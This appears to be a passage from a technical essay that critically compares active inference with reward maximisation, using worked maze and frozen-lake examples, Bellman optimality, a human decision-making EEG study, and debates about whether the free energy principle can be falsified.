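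Some programmable thermostats learn how long a house takes to warm up. Suppose one of them predicts the temperature that each of several starting times would produce, and picks the time that best fits the owner's schedule while allowing for its own uncertainty. It is then planning with a model of consequences. If it scores its plans by expected free energy, it meets Pezzulo and colleagues' requirements for sentient behaviour. If it also works backwards from a goal of 20 degrees at seven o'clock and rules out starting times that are too late, it meets their main condition for intentional behaviour.

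The definitions capture a real difference in how systems select actions, and an experimenter can test it by changing what the actions do. But "sentient" is a misleading name for this difference, because few people would say that the thermostat had become sentient.

### Is generative AI passive?

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, apply similar ideas to generative AI. They see similarities between brains and these systems, since both can be described as generative models. But an animal has to control its body and stay alive, so its model must predict how its actions will change what it senses. It can also test its best model by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues call the models that generative AI learns "passive" and argue that intervention provides a grounding essential to genuine understanding.

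Part of this argument concerns acting. A language model that has learned only to continue recorded text may pick up that people carry umbrellas when the streets are wet. It can read what happened when other people opened umbrellas, but it cannot open one to see whether rain follows. But many language models now work as agents. They run a program, read the error message and change the program, and some control robots. Such a model's observations depend on what it has just done, so "passive" no longer describes it well.

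It is harder to tell whether the agent plans. It might compare the likely results of several commands, or it might produce whatever command worked in similar cases during training. Friston and colleagues would class the second approach as reactive, since it resembles looking up the best action in a table. Success at the task does not show which approach the agent uses, but the thermostat test would help. An experimenter could change what one of the agent's tools does, let the agent see the result once, and check whether its later choices take account of the new effect. If they do, that would be evidence that the agent uses a model of consequences, but not that it computes an expected free energy.

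Friston and colleagues rule out intentional action "by definition" in a baby or an "unexplainable" neural network, because neither has a precise model of hidden states. For the network, this conclusion is premature, because it may have a model that people can't read.

The rest of the argument concerns having a body to maintain. An animal that is wrong about food or heat may die, whereas a failed task leaves a language model unchanged. Controlling a robot gives the model a body to act with, but usually not one it must maintain. A robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would be closer to an animal's situation. Bodily needs help explain an animal's preferences, while the designers of an AI system have to supply or train its preferences in some other way.

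However, agency as the 2023 definitions describe it does not require a body. Friston, Parr and their co-authors called the behaviour of simulated players of Pong and the Tower of Hanoi sentient or intentional, though these players had nothing to keep alive. If genuine understanding also requires a living body, Pezzulo and colleagues need to explain what the body adds for a system that already predicts the consequences of its actions and tests those predictions.

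## How the account differs from reward maximisation

Active inference differs from reward maximisation in how an agent scores the consequences it predicts. Planning alone does not distinguish the two, because many reinforcement learning agents also plan with a model of consequences.

### Reward, value and belief

On the reward-based account, a reward function R assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston (2021), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, take their definition of reinforcement learning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. Sutton and Barto hold that any goal can be described as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal.

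The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation defines value in terms of itself:

V(x) = maxₐ [R(x, a) + δ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)]

Here x is the present state, a is an action and x′ is a possible next state. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the task has a fixed last step, δ can be 1 and the agent can solve the equation by backward induction. It finds the best last action for every state it might be in, then the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a trip to the shops. To be at the shop, a person must drive there, and to drive there they should first put their shoes on. The solution gives an action for every state, whereas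 a policy in standard active inference is a fixed sequence of actions.

When the world is partly hidden, the agent plans over its beliefs. A probability distribution over states replaces the state x in the equation, and the agent works out how each possible observation would change that distribution. An observation brings no reward by itself, but it can lead to better choices later. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that an agent which solves this problem exactly already balances exploring and collecting reward in the best possible way. Any fair comparison with active inference has to include this agent.

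### What remains when a term drops out

Expected free energy is the negative of the sum of information gain and expected log preference. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) recover two older theories from it, expected utility theory by deleting the information gain and Bayesian optimal design by deleting the preference term.

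If the agent has no preferences, C is flat and every policy has the same expected log preference. The agent then seeks only information, like a statistician choosing the experiment that should teach her most. If no policy offers any information, only the expected log preference is left, and the agent maximises expected utility. In the maze example, a rat with flat preferences would read the cue because that is the more informative option. Once the rat has read the cue, it picks an arm as a utility maximiser would if it has its usual preferences.

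Sajid and colleagues also derive expected utility from the other form of the score by removing ambiguity and the entropy of the predicted states. Removing only ambiguity leaves risk, and an agent that minimises risk still does not maximise reward.

### Matching and maximising

Suppose C gives a good outcome a probability of 0.70 and a bad one 0.30. A reward maximiser with the log preferences as its rewards would always choose the option that guarantees the good outcome. The table gives the expected free energy (lower is better) of that option and of a 70:30 mixture, first under these preferences and then under much sharper ones.

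| Predicted outcome | G with 70:30 preferences | G with 99:1 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for certain | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 70:30 mixture, from uncertainty about the state | 0 | 0.78 |
| 70:30 mixture, from noisy observation | 0.61 | 1.39 |

Like the rat offered a lottery, an agent with 70:30 preferences prefers the mixture only if the result will reveal a hidden state. The result then provides 0.61 nats of information, which exactly cancels the mixture's expected log preference of −0.61. Preferring outcomes that match the 70:30 split is therefore equivalent to preferring information. If the preferred probability of the good outcome rises above about 0.88, the agent prefers a certain good outcome to this same mixture.

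Sajid, Ball and their co-authors write that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to encounter outcomes in proportion to their prior probability. They add that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match a target distribution.

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that minimising expected free energy is a convex Markov decision process when an agent can adapt its actions to what happens. In an ordinary Markov decision process, every visit to a state earns a fixed reward, whereas in a convex one the value of another visit depends on how often the agent's policy already takes it there. Fixed rewards can make an agent indifferent between two outcomes, but they cannot make it prefer a mixture of them to either one alone.

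### Reward maximisation as a limit

Da Costa and colleagues, with Parr among them, ask when an active inference agent would nevertheless choose the actions that maximise reward. They turn rewards into preferences by making C proportional to exp(βR), where β sets how sharply the agent prefers rewarding states. If the agent can see the state, the score of a policy becomes

G(π) = −β E[R] − H[Q(x | π)] + constant

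E[R] is the expected total reward, and H is the entropy of the states the policy is predicted to bring about. As β grows without limit, the reward term dominates the entropy term. A policy with the lowest G then also has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence of actions, and entropy matters only when several policies tie on expected reward.

Da Costa and colleagues describe this tie-break as keeping options open. That seems generous, because the entropy is calculated for a fixed sequence of actions and so measures how unpredictable the world would be, not how many choices the agent would have. A slippery floor, for example, raises this entropy without giving the agent more options.

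Choosing the best fixed sequence of actions is also weaker than Bellman optimality, which requires the best action in every state the agent might reach. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of sharp preferences, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal when the agent looks one step ahead, but not generally when it looks further. In Nuijten and de Vries's example of a route with a blocked passage, each fixed plan succeeds half the time. If success is worth 1, each plan scores 0.5, so a detour with a certain reward of 0.6 looks better. But an agent that enters, sees which passage is open and takes it will always get 1.

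Sophisticated inference finds this plan because it scores an action by its immediate expected free energy plus that of the best action in each situation that could follow. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, it coincides with backward induction and is Bellman-optimal for any finite number of steps. This result requires the agent to know the rewards and transition probabilities and, where states are hidden, to make exact inferences. The published algorithm generally approximates these inferences, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version.

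Looking ahead in this way takes a lot of computation. With four actions and three possible observations at each step, a ten-step tree has about 62 billion branches. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) raises a theoretical objection. It classes the explicit tree search of sophisticated inference as a specialised procedure and argues that, under the free energy principle, the choice of policy should ideally come from inference itself.

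The theorem shows that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation when preferences are so sharp that gaining information no longer counts for its own sake, but such preferences remove the feature that was supposed to distinguish the theory.

### Is curiosity as fundamental as reward?

Parr says in *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it* that curiosity is as fundamental to behaviour as reward, and that we act to know our world better as well as to get what we want. Sajid and colleagues support this with maze simulations in which agents minimising expected free energy sought out an informative cue, while agents maximising expected utility failed to use it. But their utility maximiser is an active inference agent with the information gain removed. It still chooses among fixed sequences of actions, so it cannot plan to use what it learns.

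A reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs does better. If the rat's log preferences are its rewards and it has two moves, gambling on an arm and staying there is worth −3.58. Reading the cue is worth 0.25 less than gambling on the first move, but the rat can then enter the correct arm, which is worth 1.14 more than a blind gamble. The total is −2.68, so the rat reads the cue even though its objective has no term for curiosity.

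We can separate the two accounts by replacing the cue with a lamp that shines green or blue depending on a coin toss in another room. The rat is unsure how the coin fell and likes the two colours exactly as much as before, but learning the result can't help it find the reward. The table compares four ways of planning. It shows expected free energy as −G, so higher is better in every row.

| What the agent maximises | Cue, then an arm | Lamp, then an arm | Gamble and stay |
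|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, ignoring future learning | −3.83 | −3.83 | −3.58 |
| Reward, planning over beliefs | −2.68 | −3.83 | −3.58 |
| −G, with fixed plans | −2.77 | −2.77 | −2.84 |
| −G, with sophisticated inference | −1.99 | −2.77 | −3.06 |

An active inference agent with fixed plans values the lamp exactly as much as the cue. A rat using sophisticated inference values the cue far more, because it considers what it could do afterwards. But if the maze has only the lamp, this rat still looks at it before gambling, whereas the reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs ignores the lamp.

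Wei's analysis explains the third row. He compares the best possible reward maximiser with a naive planner that acts as though it will never update its beliefs. He defines the value of information as the difference between their expected rewards, which is 0.89 in this maze. Adding information gain to the naive planner's reward gives the standard active inference agent, and Wei proves a bound on how much reward that agent loses relative to the optimum. On this reading, curiosity is a substitute for working out how information will be used. It takes less computation, and it can work well when the benefits are too far ahead to calculate. Wei also warns that the information gain bonus may distract an agent from its task, as the lamp does.

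Animals explore, but a good reward maximiser does too, so exploration alone does not settle Parr's claim. Supporting it would require evidence that animals will give something up for information they cannot use. A modeller could add a reward for information to the reward-maximising account, but that would concede Parr's point.

### Contests between simulated agents

Sajid, Ball and their co-authors ran an early comparison on a frozen lake of nine squares. A frisbee lay on one of two known squares and a hole on the other. An agent scored 100 for reaching the frisbee and had up to 15 steps in each episode. Each agent played 500 episodes in each of 200 runs.

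Two of the agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state and needs no model of the world. One of these took a random action 10 per cent of the time, while the other began by acting at random and gradually stopped. A Bayesian agent kept beliefs about moves and rewards, sampled 50 possible worlds from those beliefs and averaged the values it calculated for each. The last two agents used active inference, one of them with flat preferences. The frisbee stayed in the same place in half the tests and swapped places with the hole five times in the others.

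| Agent | Average score, fixed lake | Average score, changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10 per cent random | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, decreasing randomness | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover, and the active inference agent took one. But the active inference agent's model already contained the two possible arrangements of the lake, so it could infer where the frisbee was from one fall into the hole. The Bayesian agent lacked this representation and had to outweigh all the evidence it had gathered before the swap. Sajid, Ball and their co-authors acknowledge that it might have done as well with a richer model. When they varied the rewards on the fixed lake and gave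 the active inference agent corresponding preferences, the two agents behaved almost identically. The big gap in the table is therefore evidence that a good model of change helps, but it is little evidence about which objective is better.

The agent without preferences acted only out of curiosity. It fell into the hole half the time and found the frisbee the other half, because both outcomes were equally informative. On the fixed lake, it eventually had nothing left to learn, and its behaviour became aimless.

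These were small problems and simple opponents. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) judge that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. They combined it with a method that learns the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average, and tested the hybrid on 19 continuous control tasks. On seven tasks with simulated soft robots, the hybrid's average rank for learning speed was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for a version without the active inference component.

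The gain on difficult tasks is real, but it does not support the case for curiosity. The information-gain term disappears in Akgül and colleagues' derivation, and the agent explores partly by adding noise to its actions. It also learns without a model of how actions change the world, although earlier accounts treated such a model as essential to active inference. The gain seems to come from compressing the agent's observations into a simpler representation.

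### People choosing between two paths

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to people. Twenty-five participants made 120 rounds of choices while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). They chose between two paths to collect apples, which the experimenters later converted into money. The safe path always gave six apples. The risky path gave between none and twelve, with a high average in one context and a low average in the other, and the context changed at random from round to round. On some rounds, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context before choosing.

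Most participants paid when they could. Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The active inference model, with five free parameters, did better than the basic model-free and model-based reinforcement learning models, which had two and three. But it did not account for people still occasionally taking the risky path late in the experiment, when they knew that its average was low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants had begun to forget the odds and were checking them.

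But paying the ranger was also the best way to collect apples. The risky path averages 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. Someone who knows these odds can expect 6.8 apples after paying if they ask the ranger, and 6 if they don't. The ranger resembles the cue in the maze, and the experiment contained nothing like the lamp. The result counts against two basic learning models but doesn't test the reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs.

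The fitted model was also more flexible than the theory, because it had separate parameters for weighting reward, information about the context and information about the odds. The standard formula gives a nat of information the same weight as a nat of log preference, and the fit did not test that equal weighting.

The EEG results have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that expected free energy correlated with activity they traced to the frontal pole when people decided whether to ask, and with activity in the middle frontal gyrus when people chose a path. During the path choice, however, activity in the middle frontal gyrus also correlated strongly with expected reward alone. The recordings are compatible with a brain that calculates expected free energy, but they don't rule out other explanations.

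### Can preferences explain anything?

If a rat runs in circles until it starves, a modeller can say that it strongly prefers the sensations of running in circles. Choosing the preferences (C) after seeing the behaviour lets the model fit almost anything. Zhang and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, according to which any behaviour can be described as ideal Bayesian decision-making under some set of prior beliefs. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the related claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. They count this as an advantage, but a critic will reply that a framework makes no predictions if it can describe every possible behaviour.

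Parr acknowledges that critics call the free energy principle unfalsifiable, and Byrnes calls it a tautology in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. However, Byrnes accepts that a specific hypothesis about how part of the brain works can be true or false. Defenders of active inference usually make a similar argument, that experiments test specific models rather than the principle.

The same is true of reward functions, since one can always say that the circling rat finds circling rewarding. Sajid, Ball and their co-authors complain that explanations in reinforcement learning are circular: people buy coffee because it is rewarding, and we know it is rewarding because they buy it. Their complaint applies equally to prior preferences. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying preferences effectively amounts to designing a reward function. This is harmless for an engineer, who decides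 what the machine is for. But a scientist explaining an animal's behaviour has to discover its goals, and on either account needs evidence for them other than that behaviour.

The defence therefore works only if researchers commit to predictions in advance. They could use one set of choices to estimate a person's preferences and the weight she gives to information, then predict how much she will pay in a new task for information she can use and for information she can't. A reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs should pay nothing for information it can't use.
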